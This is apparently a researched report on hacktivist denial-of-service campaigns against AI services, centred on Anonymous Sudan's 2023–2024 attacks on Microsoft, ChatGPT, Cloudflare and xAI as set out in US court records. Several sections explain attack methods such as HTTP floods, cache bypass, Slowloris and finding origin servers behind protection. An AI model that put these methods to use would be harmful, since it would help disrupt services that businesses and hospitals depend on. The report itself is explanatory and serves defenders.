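# Hacktivist disruption campaigns against AI companies and services

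## Hacktivists, denial-of-service attacks and how AI services can be disrupted

Hacktivists are people or groups that attack computers to make or serve a political point, or say they do. AI companies became targets in 2023, when a group called Anonymous Sudan claimed responsibility for several ChatGPT outages as part of what Axios' *Anonymous Sudan hacking group sets sights on ChatGPT* described as a campaign against Israel and its supporters. Like most hacktivists today, the group relied on flooding a service with traffic until real users could not get through. A few others have broken into companies in the name of opposing AI.

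The collective Anonymous shaped modern hacktivism. According to ITPro's *What is hacktivism?*, the name first referred to users of the 4chan message boards who, in the early 2000s, banded together against targets they had picked on a whim. They played pranks, such as sending piles of pizza to a stranger's house, but also did more harmful things, such as knocking websites offline or publishing people's private details. Anonymous later took up political causes, but it still had no real membership, and anyone could use the name.

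Today's groups gather mostly on Telegram, a messaging app whose public channels let a few administrators reach thousands of followers. Infosecurity Magazine's *The New Hacktivists* dates the current wave to the war between Russia and Ukraine in 2022. The security company Radware now follows up to 150 groups, and in the first half of 2025 it counted 7,488 separate attack claims posted on Telegram. Most included a link to a checking service that showed the target's website failing to load. *Yet Another Diminishing Spark* (2025), a study of low-level attacks in the Israel-Gaza conflict, followed a campaign that opened two Telegram channels on 14 October 2023 to recruit volunteers to attack Israeli websites. The main channel offered training and attack tools to more than 13,000 subscribers. Some kinds of self-reported attack rose sharply just after the Israel-Gaza war began, then fell almost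 as fast.

A hacktivist group can make a service unavailable, break into a company's network and copy data out (exfiltration), or falsely claim to have done either, which takes only an online post. SOCRadar, a threat-intelligence company, warns that hacktivists frequently pass off old data and unrelated outages as their own work. The difference between disruption and theft matters for AI companies because taking a chatbot offline for an hour requires different skills from stealing a model. At the time of the ChatGPT outages, Axios thought it unlikely that Anonymous Sudan was getting into OpenAI's internal networks.

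### How a denial-of-service attack works

A denial-of-service attack uses up a server's limited resources, such as network bandwidth, memory or processor time. *Understanding and Responding to Distributed Denial-of-Service Attacks* (2024), a guide that the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with the FBI and a body serving state and local governments, distinguishes between attacks from one or a few computers and distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many machines send traffic at once. A defender can block a single address quickly, but blocking tens of thousands without shutting out customers is much harder.

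The attacker first needs machines, which may be a botnet, a set of hijacked devices (such as home routers and cameras) that one operator controls. The attacker may also rent cloud servers or pay a DDoS-for-hire service, which sells attacks by the day, week or month. The attacker then chooses a target address and a way to hide. Some floods use forged sender addresses, but web requests generally cannot, because the two computers have to exchange messages before the server accepts a request. Attackers therefore often send web requests through open proxies, machines that forward anyone's traffic and so hide where it came from.

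Then the operator gives the order and every machine starts sending junk requests. The target has to process these alongside the real ones, and as the backlog grows, real users wait until their browsers time out. Many try again, which adds to the load. When the operator stops, or the defender finds a pattern to filter on, the service usually comes back undamaged.

Floods differ in which resource they exhaust. A network-layer flood fills the link between the target and the rest of the internet, and engineers usually measure it in bits per second. The traffic can be meaningless, but there must be more of it than the link can carry, and big providers have very large links. The largest attack in Cloudflare's *2025 Q4 DDoS threat report* reached 31.4 terabits (trillion bits) per second, a record at the time. Cloudflare, which filters and delivers traffic for about a fifth of the world's websites,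 says its own network can carry 500 terabits per second.

An application-layer flood, or Layer 7 attack, consists of requests that look like ordinary use, such as page loads or logins. Engineers measure it in requests per second. CSIAC's *What is a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack?*, an explainer from a US Defense Department information centre, explains that the attack works because the server uses resources to handle every request. A short message can set off a database lookup, a password check or, in a chatbot's case, many seconds of computing on expensive chips.

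An application-layer flood can overwhelm a service with far less traffic than it would take to fill the service's network link. Cloudflare (2026) blocked 14.4 trillion attack requests in the third quarter of 2026, carrying 95.1 petabytes of traffic, or about 6.6 kilobytes per request on average. If a login system can check 2,000 passwords a second, requests of that size could use up its capacity at roughly 100 megabits per second, which a single good home connection can send. Filling a 100-gigabit link to the same system would take nearly a thousand times as much traffic. Application-layer floods are also harder to filter, because any one of the requests could have come from a customer.

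The contrast has limits. Of the 18.2 million network-layer attacks that Cloudflare blocked in that quarter, 98% stayed under one gigabit per second. The company considers that rate more than enough to overwhelm a server or website, which is true when no protection service absorbs the traffic first. Most attacks were also brief, with 96% ending in less than ten minutes. Cloudflare (2025) recorded a month-to-month rise of as much as 347% in attack traffic against AI companies in September 2025. A one-month jump is little evidence of the usual level of attacks, and no evidence of who sent the traffic or why.

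### The path of a chatbot request

A question typed into a chatbot passes through several systems before it reaches a model, and each can fail separately. OpenAI's published accounts of its outages show how this happens. Faults and maintenance errors, not attacks, caused the outages below, but an attack that overloads one of these systems affects users in much the same way.

The request first reaches a content-delivery network (CDN), a company such as Cloudflare whose data centres stand between the public and the site. The CDN keeps copies of pages close to users, applies rules against DDoS attacks and passes the remaining traffic on. If it fails, users cannot reach the sites behind it, even if those sites are working. SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025) reported that a Cloudflare fault took ChatGPT offline on 18 November 2025.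 The disruption lasted about five and a half hours and was caused by a configuration file that had doubled in size. Prince (2025) recounts in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* that Cloudflare's own engineers at first mistook the symptoms for a huge DDoS attack, partly because the company's separately hosted status page happened to go down at the same time. The engineers had the best view of the network, so an outsider who sees only an error page has little chance of telling an attack from a fault.

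DDoS defences can themselves disrupt a service. In September 2025, OpenAI traced blank ChatGPT screens to misconfigured DDoS rules that had blocked part of the page's code. Up to 20% of page loads failed to show a response, although the model had generated one. In July 2026, an infrastructure provider's faulty network maintenance caused errors in OpenAI's services. After an initial recovery, the provider's automated DDoS protections began dropping traffic, causing a second wave of errors (OpenAI, 2026).

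Login depends on a database of accounts. When that database restarted unexpectedly on 21 July 2026, new sign-ins to ChatGPT failed for some users during two short periods. People who had already signed in could keep using it, and OpenAI found no direct effect on the model or on completed answers through its API, the interface that other companies' software uses. A flood of login attempts would probably also disrupt new sign-ins without affecting people already signed in.

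OpenAI's web front end, which serves the chat page and manages sessions, failed a week earlier. A routing change sent too much traffic to a small part of the available capacity, and for about 40 minutes affected users could not load the site, start new sessions or sign in. Of these incidents, this one most resembles an application-layer flood, in which a set of machines receives more requests than it can answer.

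The API gateway sits behind the front end and receives requests from the chat page and from customers' programs. A rate limiter there stops any one user from sending too many. On 2 June 2026 the rate-limiting service behind Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, malfunctioned, and OpenAI wrongly turned users away with the error code for "too many requests". Other API requests were accepted but waited before the model began work on them. Overload causes the same kind of wait in the queue, where a load balancer groups requests into batches and distributes them among machines. As the queue lengthens, answers start later and some requests time out.

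The last stage is inference, which means running a trained model to answer a request. Inference runs on GPUs, chips that do the model's arithmetic in parallel, and keeping spare ones idle is expensive. When OpenAI accidentally withdrew several inference engines at once on 4 March 2026, errors and delays rose across many models for half an hour. In June 2025, a routine software update disconnected many of OpenAI's GPU servers from the network, and at the peak about 35% of ChatGPT requests and 25% of API requests failed.

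Inference is fragile even without an attacker. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025) classified 156 serious incidents at Microsoft over three months. They attributed about 60% to the inference engine, and about 40% of those were timeouts. An attacker who reaches the GPUs may not need many requests to disrupt the service, since some prompts require far more computing than others.

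### Why an outage does not expose the model

Model weights are the numbers a model learned in training, and whoever copies them can run the model. In the system that Ranganathan and colleagues describe, the gateway receives requests, the load balancer distributes them, and only the inference engine loads the weights. An attacker who overwhelms the login page is therefore still several systems away from the weights and has no account or password for the next system.

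Overload also tends to block access to systems. During the Cloudflare outage, users of the company's access-control product could not authenticate. Each failed attempt led to an error page, and Prince notes that none of those users reached the application behind it. Even an attacker who exhausts the GPUs themselves gets only delays and errors, not the model's weights. Copying the weights would require a way to run commands or read files on the machines that store them, and then a way to move a very large file out of the network.

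Security engineers distinguish between availability, whether a service works for its users, and confidentiality, whether its secrets stay secret. TechTarget considers a DDoS attack unlikely to affect the confidentiality of data, but adds that such attacks usually serve as cover for something worse. "Usually" seems too strong, since anyone can rent a DDoS attack and most end within minutes. CISA's guide says only that attackers can combine a DDoS attack with others. A DDoS attack might well keep a security team busy while somebody else breaks in, but the break-in would be a separate attack.

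### What an outage costs

More than a billion people use AI, and businesses have built it into customer service and software development. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed on the same morning and recovered within a few hours. Walker (2026) observed in *Widespread AI outage underway* that individual outages are common, but that it was unusual for all three services to fail together. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* reported a routing error at OpenAI and a failure at a SpaceX data centre in Memphis that affected Grok and some of SpaceX's computing customers, but no confirmed common cause. Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that the costs of downtime include lost revenue, idle staff, delayed decisions and breaches of service contracts, but gave no figure. The advice was to keep a second model and a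 fallback procedure ready, which would limit the disruption from an attack on one provider as well as from an accident.

AI services already fail often without hacktivist attacks. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*, summarising an analysis of user complaints on the outage-tracking site Downdetector, reports 51 days of marked disruption to AI services in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of them, which the analysis links to rapid growth. An attack that caused an outage of an hour or two would hardly stand out in such a quarter. With outages this frequent, a group that wants credit could also easily claim one it didn't cause.

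### Kinds of evidence

Court records can draw on seized computers and private messages, but they cover only the people whom police have identified, and indictments give the prosecution's side. The groups' own posts are plentiful but boastful. Outage records show that a service failed but seldom show why. Network companies count attacks well but see only the traffic that crosses their networks. Honeypots (decoy machines that researchers set up to attract attacks) also miss some attacks, and those in *Yet Another Diminishing Spark* missed floods that went straight from attacker to victim. Reports that tie a group to a government often withhold the evidence. Break-in cases are few, and some rest on what the intruder chose to publish. Laboratory experiments measure attacks exactly, but the systems they test may lack a commercial service's defences. Threat models, which group attackers by skill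 and resources, rest largely on expert judgement.

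## Court records on Anonymous Sudan's attacks on Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI

Most of the public evidence about Anonymous Sudan comes from two documents that prosecutors in Los Angeles unsealed on 16 October 2024. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), a grand jury accused two Sudanese brothers, Ahmed Salah Yousif Omer and Alaa Salah Yusuuf Omer, of conspiring with others to damage computers between January 2023 and March 2024. The indictment lists 145 "overt acts", the steps that members allegedly took to carry out the conspiracy. The *Affidavit*, which FBI agent Elliott Peterson swore on 20 March 2024 to obtain a warrant for Ahmed's arrest, draws on the group's servers and on interviews with Ahmed, a sibling and victims' employees.

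Both documents give only the prosecution's case. A grand jury needs probable cause, not proof beyond reasonable doubt, and it normally hears no defence. Peterson likewise aimed to show probable cause and left out some of what he knew. Prosecutors attribute most of the attacks to Ahmed "or another co-conspirator", so they don't specify who gave each command. Ahmed faces separate charges over the attacks on Microsoft, the game company Riot Games and the Cedars-Sinai hospital in Los Angeles. The attacks on OpenAI, Cloudflare and xAI appear only among the conspiracy's overt acts, so a jury could convict both brothers without deciding whether the group attacked ChatGPT.

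### How investigators identified the Omer brothers

After Anonymous Sudan attacked PayPal in July 2023, the company's staff found customer accounts that they believed members of the group had used, which gave the FBI an important lead. Peterson obtained records for the email addresses linked to those accounts, and these led to several email accounts that Ahmed used. The group also built and sold attack tools, which political hackers rarely do, according to Axios' *Feds unmask duo running one of the most prolific hacker gangs* (2024). Selling the tools also exposed the group, because an investigator could pose as a customer.

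Peterson tested the group's attack service with the help of a cooperating witness. The witness wrote to "WilfordCEO", the contact listed in the group's advertisements, and agreed to pay $600 in bitcoin. When the witness mentioned plans to attack Google and Amazon, WilfordCEO recommended a method called "overload", then sent the address of a server. Peterson logged in and recognised the opening screen from the group's Telegram posts. His test confirmed that paying customers could launch working attacks.

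Peterson also examined the group's command-and-control server, the computer from which it directed attacks. A database there included the attacks he had launched in his test, so he could check its accuracy. It recorded more than 35,000 attacks in about a year. Many attacks from the administrator's account matched ones the group had claimed on Telegram. These logs are the best evidence in either document, since the operators had little reason to exaggerate in records they kept for themselves. Peterson used the logs, the source code, emails, browsing histories and internet address records to conclude that Ahmed and one co-conspirator were the main operators, and that people based in Sudan led the group, contrary to a popular theory that it was a Russian front.

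According to the U.S. Department of Justice, a program that let the group's servers communicate with one another contained a comment that read "Websocket API for Ahmed's server" and credited "Alaa Sala". In an interview on 20 March 2024, Ahmed's brother told Peterson that he had written back-end code for the attack tool, which fits the indictment's account of Alaa. He said Ahmed was mainly responsible for the tool and ran it from a laptop, sometimes in the home they shared in Sudan.

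About an hour into that interview, the group's Telegram channel carried a post saying that an attack on the United Arab Emirates had started. The sibling was very unlikely to have started it himself, since he was talking to an FBI agent at the time. Peterson asked him to phone Ahmed, and the two spoke in Arabic, which Peterson does not understand. The sibling then said that Ahmed had stopped the attack, and the Telegram post disappeared. The deletion is good evidence that Ahmed controlled the channel or could reach someone who did. It is weaker evidence that he controlled the attack tool, because Peterson had not yet verified that the Emirates were under attack.

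Peterson interviewed Ahmed the same day. Ahmed admitted being WilfordCEO and helping to administer both the tool and Anonymous Sudan. Peterson reported no admission about any particular victim.

### Microsoft, June and July 2023

On 5 June 2023, Microsoft's Outlook webmail failed, and Anonymous Sudan posted links to Check Host, a public service that tests whether a website responds. The group boasted that almost all of Microsoft's major services had been down for more than an hour and a half. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that the group used its command-and-control server to attack Microsoft from 5 to 9 June. Redmondmag's *Microsoft's Early June Service Outages Due to DDoS Attacks* (2023) reports that the Azure Portal, the website where customers manage their rented cloud computers, also had interruptions on 9 June.

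Directions on Microsoft (2023) recalled that Microsoft blamed an unusual spike in traffic when reporters first asked about the outages. Anonymous Sudan accused the company of lying, promised to teach it "the lesson of honesty" and demanded money. On 16 June Microsoft acknowledged that it had suffered DDoS attacks, and a spokesperson told the Associated Press that Anonymous Sudan was behind them. The company did not specify which outages the attacks had caused. Its first explanation may have been honest, since application-layer floods are easy to mistake for real demand.

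Microsoft's (2023) technical account used the company's own label for the group, Storm-1359. It judged that the attackers probably relied on rented servers, open proxies and DDoS tools, and described three kinds of application-layer attack.

An HTTP(S) flood sends millions of web requests from IP addresses around the world. Most websites encrypt their traffic, so each new visitor's browser first completes a "handshake" in which the two sides agree on keys. The server has to do cryptographic calculations for the handshake before it receives the request, and then it has to process the request. An attacker who keeps opening new connections forces the server to repeat both steps until it runs out of processor time or memory.

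A cache bypass sends requests past a content-delivery network's stored copies to the site's own servers, known as the origin. Ten thousand requests for the same page would normally put almost no load on the origin, because the network would answer them all from one copy. The attacker therefore requests addresses that no one has requested before, for example by adding random characters to the end of a real one. The network has no copy under that address, so it forwards the request to the origin. The indictment may contain an example from another attack. In October 2023 the group flooded the Jerusalem Post's website, partly through the home page's address followed by a question mark and an insulting slogan. An ending like that can force a cache to fetch a fresh copy, though the group may have intended only the insult.

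Slowloris, the last method, needs little traffic. As Microsoft describes it, the attacker opens a connection and requests a file, such as an image, then accepts the data very slowly or never confirms that it has arrived. Engineers often call this a slow-read attack and use "Slowloris" for an attack that sends the request itself slowly. While the server waits, it keeps the connection open and the file in memory. A server can hold only a limited number of connections, so when the attacker occupies them all, new visitors cannot connect. The defender can cut off slow connections sooner, but this may also disconnect real users with bad phone signals.

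Microsoft found no evidence that the attackers had reached customer data. It adjusted the web application firewall that filters requests to its cloud services. According to the indictment, the group attacked again on 14 July and 19 July and posted Check Host links that showed the file-storage service OneDrive and then the Azure Portal offline. Prosecutors do not state how long either disruption lasted. A Check Host result records only whether a site answered at the moment of the test, so an outage of a minute or two could be enough to show a site as offline.

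The evidence of harm in June is better. Microsoft employees told Peterson that the attacks had affected Outlook and other services on the Azure cloud, including at a data centre in the Los Angeles region. They put the losses in the millions of dollars and mentioned the time staff had spent responding. Peterson gave no breakdown, so the figure might be mostly lost business or mostly staff time.

### ChatGPT, 7 to 9 November 2023

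By late October 2023, the group was attacking a well-known American organization every few days. The U.S. Department of Justice lists attacks on CNN and The Washington Post, then the Associated Press, Yahoo News and the retailer Target, all within about a week. The group attacked OpenAI next, on 7 November. OpenAI had just held DevDay, where it announced that users could build their own versions of ChatGPT. ChatGPT then had about 100 million weekly users.

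OpenAI opened an investigation at 19:52 Pacific time on Tuesday 7 November. At 20:33 it reported that ChatGPT and the API were having periodic outages despite "a couple mitigations". At 20:47 it reported a fix.

Some developers remained cut off for hours. In *Partial outage across ChatGPT and the API* (2023), a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, they reported getting "too many requests" errors although they were nowhere near their limits. One suspected that the system was blocking certain internet addresses, because the same program worked for some users and not for others. Two error messages that developers posted gave waiting times of roughly 22 and 21 hours, and both waits would have ended within 20 minutes of 24 hours after OpenAI opened its investigation. This is consistent with that suspicion, and OpenAI or Cloudflare may well have imposed 24-hour blocks on addresses that seemed to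 send too much traffic. Several of the developers ran their programs on large shared cloud platforms, where customers can share an address.

A worse outage on Wednesday morning caused errors across all of OpenAI's services for 94 minutes, from 5:42 to 7:16. IsDown's *Outage in OpenAI* (2023), a copy of the company's status notices, records that engineers identified an issue at 6:50 and reported a fix at 7:33. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI's ChatGPT and APIs affected by 'periodic outages' after DDoS attack* (2023), this outage hit every user, while Tuesday's hit only some.

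Later on Wednesday, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that use of the new features was "far outpacing our expectations" and warned of instability "due to load". OpenAI had already postponed the wider release of custom chatbots, which it had planned for Monday.

The outages resumed that afternoon. OpenAI's *Periodic outages across ChatGPT and API* (2023) records a new investigation at 12:03 and a fix at 12:41, but the company was still seeing outages at 17:23. Users saw notices about high demand and "bad gateway" errors, which appear when one server gets no valid response from another. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Resolves Periodic ChatGPT And API Outages Caused By DDoS Attacks* (2023) reported that some users who had logged out could not log back in. At 19:49, almost exactly 24 hours after its first notice, OpenAI attributed the outages to "an abnormal traffic pattern reflective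 of a DDoS attack". It closed the incident at 13:21 on Thursday. Kelly's *OpenAI says ChatGPT outages may be caused by targeted attack* reports that the company told CNN no user information had been compromised.

The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that the group used its own server to attack OpenAI's servers on 7 and 8 November, causing "significant disruption" to ChatGPT. Prosecutors cite three Telegram posts from 8 November. The group claimed in the first that some ChatGPT functions had stopped working, and in the second that the ChatGPT link was "completely dead now worldwide". In the third, it said it had kept attacking Microsoft until the company admitted the cause, and it threatened to do the same to OpenAI.

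The evidence leaves some doubt about which outages the attack caused. OpenAI attached its statement about abnormal traffic to the incident that began at 12:03 on Wednesday. The company wrote only that it had identified "the problem" and fixed it when describing the morning failure. Kovacs nevertheless reported in *Major ChatGPT Outage Caused by DDoS Attack* that OpenAI had confirmed that an apparent attack caused Wednesday's major outage. Prosecutors give dates but no times. Peterson interviewed employees of Microsoft, PayPal and a game company about their disruptions, but he mentions no such interview in his passage on OpenAI.

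Attack traffic probably arrived while DevDay's new features were already straining the system, so Altman's explanation and OpenAI's later one were probably both partly right. Heavy demand leaves less spare capacity to absorb a flood of traffic. Other chatbots also had problems that Wednesday. Claude users saw a message about "unexpected capacity constraints", and Google's Bard had an outage. Prosecutors list no attack on either service that week, and some of the load on them may have come from people who had given up on ChatGPT.

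Accounts of the group's later claims against OpenAI are less consistent. Peterson reports that the group threatened in November to continue its attacks unless OpenAI changed ChatGPT's behaviour and dismissed its "head of research", while SC Media links that demand to a claim made months after the first attacks. Croft (2024), in *OpenAI hit by Anonymous Sudan DDoS for executive's political comments*, reports that the group also claimed an attack on 14 February 2024. Prosecutors left that claim out of the indictment.

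### Cloudflare and xAI

On 9 November, the day OpenAI closed its incident, the group attacked Cloudflare, the company that carried OpenAI's web traffic. It claimed on Telegram that Cloudflare was "strongly down" and posted a Check Host link. In a statement quoted by Security Affairs, Cloudflare said the attack had affected none of its customers or services. The group claimed that the attack had lasted an hour and mocked Cloudflare for failing to protect its own website. The two accounts are compatible. Cloudflare hosts its public website on separate equipment, so a flood of traffic may well have taken that site offline while the network that shields other sites, including ChatGPT, kept running.

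Three days later the group offered to sell a way around Cloudflare's protection. The U.S. Department of Justice quotes the group's claim that 10,000 requests per second could then bring down any website behind Cloudflare. Such a method would let an attacker reach a website's own server without overwhelming Cloudflare first, but the indictment contains no sign that anyone bought or tested it.

Prosecutors devote one sentence to xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. They allege that on 6 January 2024 Ahmed or a co-conspirator used the command-and-control server to launch a DDoS attack on api.x.ai, which they describe as the website for Grok. They cite no Telegram post or Check Host link, and do not allege that the service failed. If the allegation is true, the group targeted a second AI company. The lack of a cited Telegram post suggests that the attack did not fully succeed, since Anonymous Sudan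 usually advertised its successes. Five days earlier, according to the indictment, the group had attacked Reddit, the game shop Steam, the code-sharing site GitHub and two other companies.

### The group's level of skill

The security company CrowdStrike, which helped the investigation, found it "remarkable" that two people with modest time and money could disrupt major online services. It attributed their success to high-bandwidth rented servers, techniques for getting past DDoS defences and skill at quickly finding API endpoints that would fail under load. An endpoint is an address where a program accepts requests, such as the one that checks a password. Tom Scholl of Amazon Web Services, quoted in CyberScoop's *Alleged Anonymous Sudan leaders charged, prolific gang's tool disabled*, was surprised by "the ease with which they were impacting high profile targets".

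Cloudflare's *Inside LameDuck* (2024), named after the company's label for the group, describes these methods in more detail. The group sometimes picked endpoints that required heavy processing and attacked at the target's busiest times. It also hit several parts of a service at once and kept its request rate fairly low so that the traffic blended in with real use. This approach works well for a small attacker, and it differs from the group's claim in September 2023 that it was preparing for more than 100 million requests per second. ChatGPT would have suited the approach during DevDay week, because its requests needed a lot of processing and demand was unusually high, but neither court document identifies which part of ChatGPT the group hit.

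The private messages in the indictment make the group look less accomplished. In February 2023 Ahmed asked someone else to attack the CIA's website because his own servers "got ban[ned]", presumably by the company that rented them out. On 15 April he wrote that he needed help taking down Google with an "l4" attack because he could not do it himself. Such an attack floods layer 4, the part of the network that opens and manages connections, below the level of web pages. This takes a large volume of traffic, and Google can absorb more than almost anyone. In September the group attacked Google's search page and app store, but prosecutors do not allege that either went down.

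In an exchange on 22 May 2023, Ahmed offered "good money" to anyone who could find the "backend" of the website of Israel's Home Front Command, which warns the public of attacks. He wanted to take the site down. A site behind a DDoS protection service shows visitors only that service's address. Defenders try to keep the origin server's address secret because an attacker who learns it can flood the server directly. The other person sent Ahmed an address, and he replied that he had attacked it but the site still would not go down. The address may have been wrong, or the site may have had other servers. Ahmed understood the standard method for getting around DDoS protection, but he relied on someone else for the hard part, finding the address, and did not succeed.

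Most of these requests for help date from the first half of 2023, and the group seems to have improved. On the same day in May, Ahmed had asked how to take down Red Alert, an app that warns Israelis of incoming rockets. On 7 October, as Hamas attacked Israel, he opened the Red Alert website at 4:11 UTC. Three minutes later the group began flooding four addresses with traffic, including ones that served data to alert apps. By 4:33 it had claimed that two such apps were unavailable. The speed fits CrowdStrike's account, although Ahmed had months to study the target. A week later a co-conspirator tried to buy access to as many Israeli proxies as possible, probably because some Israeli sites were blocking foreign traffic.

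The work was also less of a two-man effort than CrowdStrike suggests, since prosecutors describe five people. Ahmed ran the attack infrastructure, directed attacks, posted claims and negotiated with customers. His brother Alaa wrote code and gave programming support. An unindicted co-conspirator shared most of Ahmed's duties. Another helped run the infrastructure and developed SkyNet, one of the group's attack tool sets, so the brothers ran the operation but relied on someone else for an important part of their software. The fifth person was the group's spokesperson. None of the five had the listed job of breaking into networks.

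The court records contain little evidence that Anonymous Sudan broke into its victims' systems. Prosecutors state that members "claimed to" steal data, and the only clear case they list of the group altering a victim's system is the defacement of the Nyeri county government's website in Kenya. The group also boasted that it had reached the "backend" of the game League of Legends. Employees of a Los Angeles game company confirmed to Peterson that attacks on 4 and 5 July 2023 had caused major disruption, but he reported no break-in. On this record, the group's members were capable DDoS operators who learned through practice, and nothing in either document suggests that they could have entered OpenAI's network.

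### The harm done

The attacks caused serious damage despite their limited technical depth. US victims lost more than $10 million, according to a Justice Department statement quoted in The Record's *Sudanese brothers charged for 'Anonymous Sudan' attacks targeting critical infrastructure* (2024). Microsoft and PayPal employees both reported losses in the millions, so those two companies may account for much of the total. Neither court document gives a figure for OpenAI or xAI. OpenAI would have lost some API revenue and many hours of engineers' time, but these records don't contain enough information to calculate the amount.

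Some of the worst disruption was outside the United States. After the group attacked Sudatchad, a telecommunications provider in Chad, in January 2024, the monitoring company NetBlocks published a graphic showing that the provider had lost all internet connectivity. This is stronger evidence than a Check Host link because NetBlocks made its own measurements. A co-conspirator had written to NetBlocks to ask about the outage, then wrote again, posing as a journalist, to ask it to credit Anonymous Sudan.

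The attack on Cedars-Sinai came on 16 February 2024. Prosecutors allege that it affected multiple systems and forced the hospital to send emergency patients elsewhere. Peterson wrote that the diversion lasted several hours, and the Justice Department later said it lasted about eight. The group claimed the attack the same day, accepted responsibility for "any collateral damage" and presented it as revenge for the bombing of hospitals in Gaza. Martin Estrada, then the chief federal prosecutor in Los Angeles, told reporters that a guilty verdict would be the first US cybercrime conviction tied to physical harm, according to CBS News' *2 Sudanese brothers charged with running cyberattack-for-hire gang*.

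Prosecutors name web addresses at Cedars-Sinai for a find-a-doctor page and a patient portal, but an emergency department does not obviously need either. Ahmed also sent someone a screenshot of connections to other parts of the hospital's website and to outside services, many of them apparently closed. Staff may have depended on one of these, or the flood may have filled a network link that clinical systems shared with the public site. Prosecutors do not say which, and the attackers may not have known, because someone who floods a web page from outside cannot see what else depends on the same servers.

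## What the attackers say they want, and what they sell

Anonymous Sudan justified its attacks in public Telegram posts, arranged some of them in private messages and published price lists for the use of its tools. The posts, messages and price lists are all evidence of motive, but none is conclusive.

The group's channels had up to 80,000 subscribers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, and CrowdStrike notes that it typically posted in Arabic, English and Russian. Its public posts show which causes it wanted to be associated with, but they are weaker evidence of why it chose a particular target. Some posts were misleading. In February 2023 the group promoted its own DDoS service as though it were a customer, telling followers that it had run tests and found "the best reliable ddos service for you". The post named the service's owner as WilfordCEO, Ahmed Omer's alias.

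Private messages should be more candid, but Ahmed boasted in private too, and often sent people screenshots of his attack logs. Prosecutors also chose the messages to prove that the attacks took place, so the messages contain little about the reasons for them. The price lists show that the group wanted customers, but not how many it had. Peterson found more than 100 users of the attack tool, including its administrators.

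### The reasons given for attacking OpenAI

*DDoS attack leads to significant disruption in ChatGPT services* (Paganini, 2023) reproduces the four reasons the group posted in November 2023 for attacking OpenAI. First, the group accused the company of cooperating with Israel, citing Sam Altman's willingness to invest more there and his meetings with Israeli officials such as Benjamin Netanyahu. Second, it complained that weapons developers and intelligence agencies such as Mossad use AI, and that Israel uses it to oppress Palestinians. Third, it said that OpenAI is American and that the group was still targeting "any American company". Fourth, it accused ChatGPT of a general bias towards Israel and against Palestine, and wanted this fixed.

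OpenAI's nationality explains little about why the group chose it, since thousands of companies are American. The complaints about Israel are more specific, and the group made them a month into the war in Gaza. None of the four complaints is an objection to AI itself. The complaint about weapons comes closest, but the group objected to who was using AI and against whom, and it named no OpenAI product or contract. The complaint about bias implies that the group wanted ChatGPT changed rather than shut down.

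Axios reported that a month later the group claimed responsibility for another outage, of about 40 minutes, and promised to keep attacking until OpenAI fired Tal Broda, its head of research platform, and ChatGPT stopped having "dehumanizing views of Palestinians". Broda had posted messages in support of Israel. Outsiders could have checked whether he had left, but the group set no test for the chatbot's views, so it could have kept calling that demand unmet indefinitely.

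The group also wanted credit. On 8 November it promised to force OpenAI to admit that the outages were a DDoS attack, and OpenAI did so that evening. OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent when its customers expected an explanation, but its statement also confirmed to potential buyers of attacks that the group could disrupt ChatGPT. Prosecutors cite no stated reason for the attack on xAI two months later.

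### Prices and demands for money

On 11 November, three days after it declared ChatGPT dead worldwide, the group posted a price list. It followed this with several other offers, which the U.S. Department of Justice and Peterson record:

| Date | What the group offered | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November 2023 | Access to "vip power" | $100 a day, $600 a week or $1,700 a month |
| 12 November 2023 | A way around Cloudflare's protection | $5,000 |
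| 21 February 2024 | Up to 100 attacks a day, with 2 TB of "power" | $300 a day |
| 21 February 2024 | Three weeks' use of a tool that customers' own programs could control | $3,000 |
| 2 March 2024 | Shutting down internet providers in specified countries | $500 an hour |
| 6 March 2024 | Up to 100 attacks a day, with 1 TB of "power" | $150 a day, or $30 for a test |

These prices were high. *Getting Bored of Cyberwar* (Vu, Thomas and colleagues, 2022), a study of hacking during the war in Ukraine, put the cheapest DDoS services at $5 a month, and Anonymous Sudan was asking 340 times as much. Customers can't easily judge an attack service before paying for it, so a famous outage helps show that it works, which may have justified much of the premium.

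The indictment contains no sales figure, but the group's income was probably modest. If 100 customers had each bought one week at $600, the group would have taken in $60,000, though some may have bought far more and others only a test.

The group also tried to make victims pay. On 5 June 2023 it asked Microsoft for $1 million, which it called "peanuts for a company like you", and offered in return to stop the attack and teach Microsoft's experts how to repel it. On the same day it also attached a political message to the attack, telling Americans to blame their own government for thinking about intervening in Sudan.

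In July 2023 the group flooded Archive of Our Own, a non-profit fan fiction site, with traffic. The next day it gave the site 24 hours to consider negotiating a price for stopping the attacks and helping with its defences. Cloudflare puts the demand at $30,000 in bitcoin, and reports that the group first asked Scandinavian Airlines for $3,500 and later for $3 million. That increase of more than 800-fold looks improvised, because a serious extortionist would probably have started with some idea of what an airline could pay.

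The group combined extortion and advertising most clearly in March 2024, when it attacked Zain, a telecommunications company in Bahrain. Peterson quotes a post in which the group told Zain to get in touch if it wanted the attack to stop, so that "we can make a deal". Two days later the group announced that it had reached a deal, and in the same post it invited readers to order an attack "of any scale". Neither court document confirms that Zain paid, and the group had an obvious reason to tell future customers and victims that Zain had.

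Prosecutors list no demand for money from OpenAI.

### Ideology or advertising

Estrada, the Los Angeles prosecutor, said in an interview that Stars and Stripes carried that the unusual feature was "the predominance of the ideological motive, with financial sprinkled in". Krebs on Security (2024), summarising the FBI's complaint, described the high-profile attacks as "effectively commercials" for a DDoS-for-hire business.

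A good deal of evidence supports Estrada. The group often attacked targets with some connection to a grievance, including ones that few potential customers would have heard of. Cloudflare found that the group's attacks on prominent targets coincided with political events. The group attacked Swedish organisations, saying it was punishing the burning of Qurans, and it attacked Kenya as relations between the Kenyan and Sudanese governments worsened. Some of its demands could not have earned it any money. After one attack, it asked followers to get a message to Elon Musk: "Open Starlink in Sudan."

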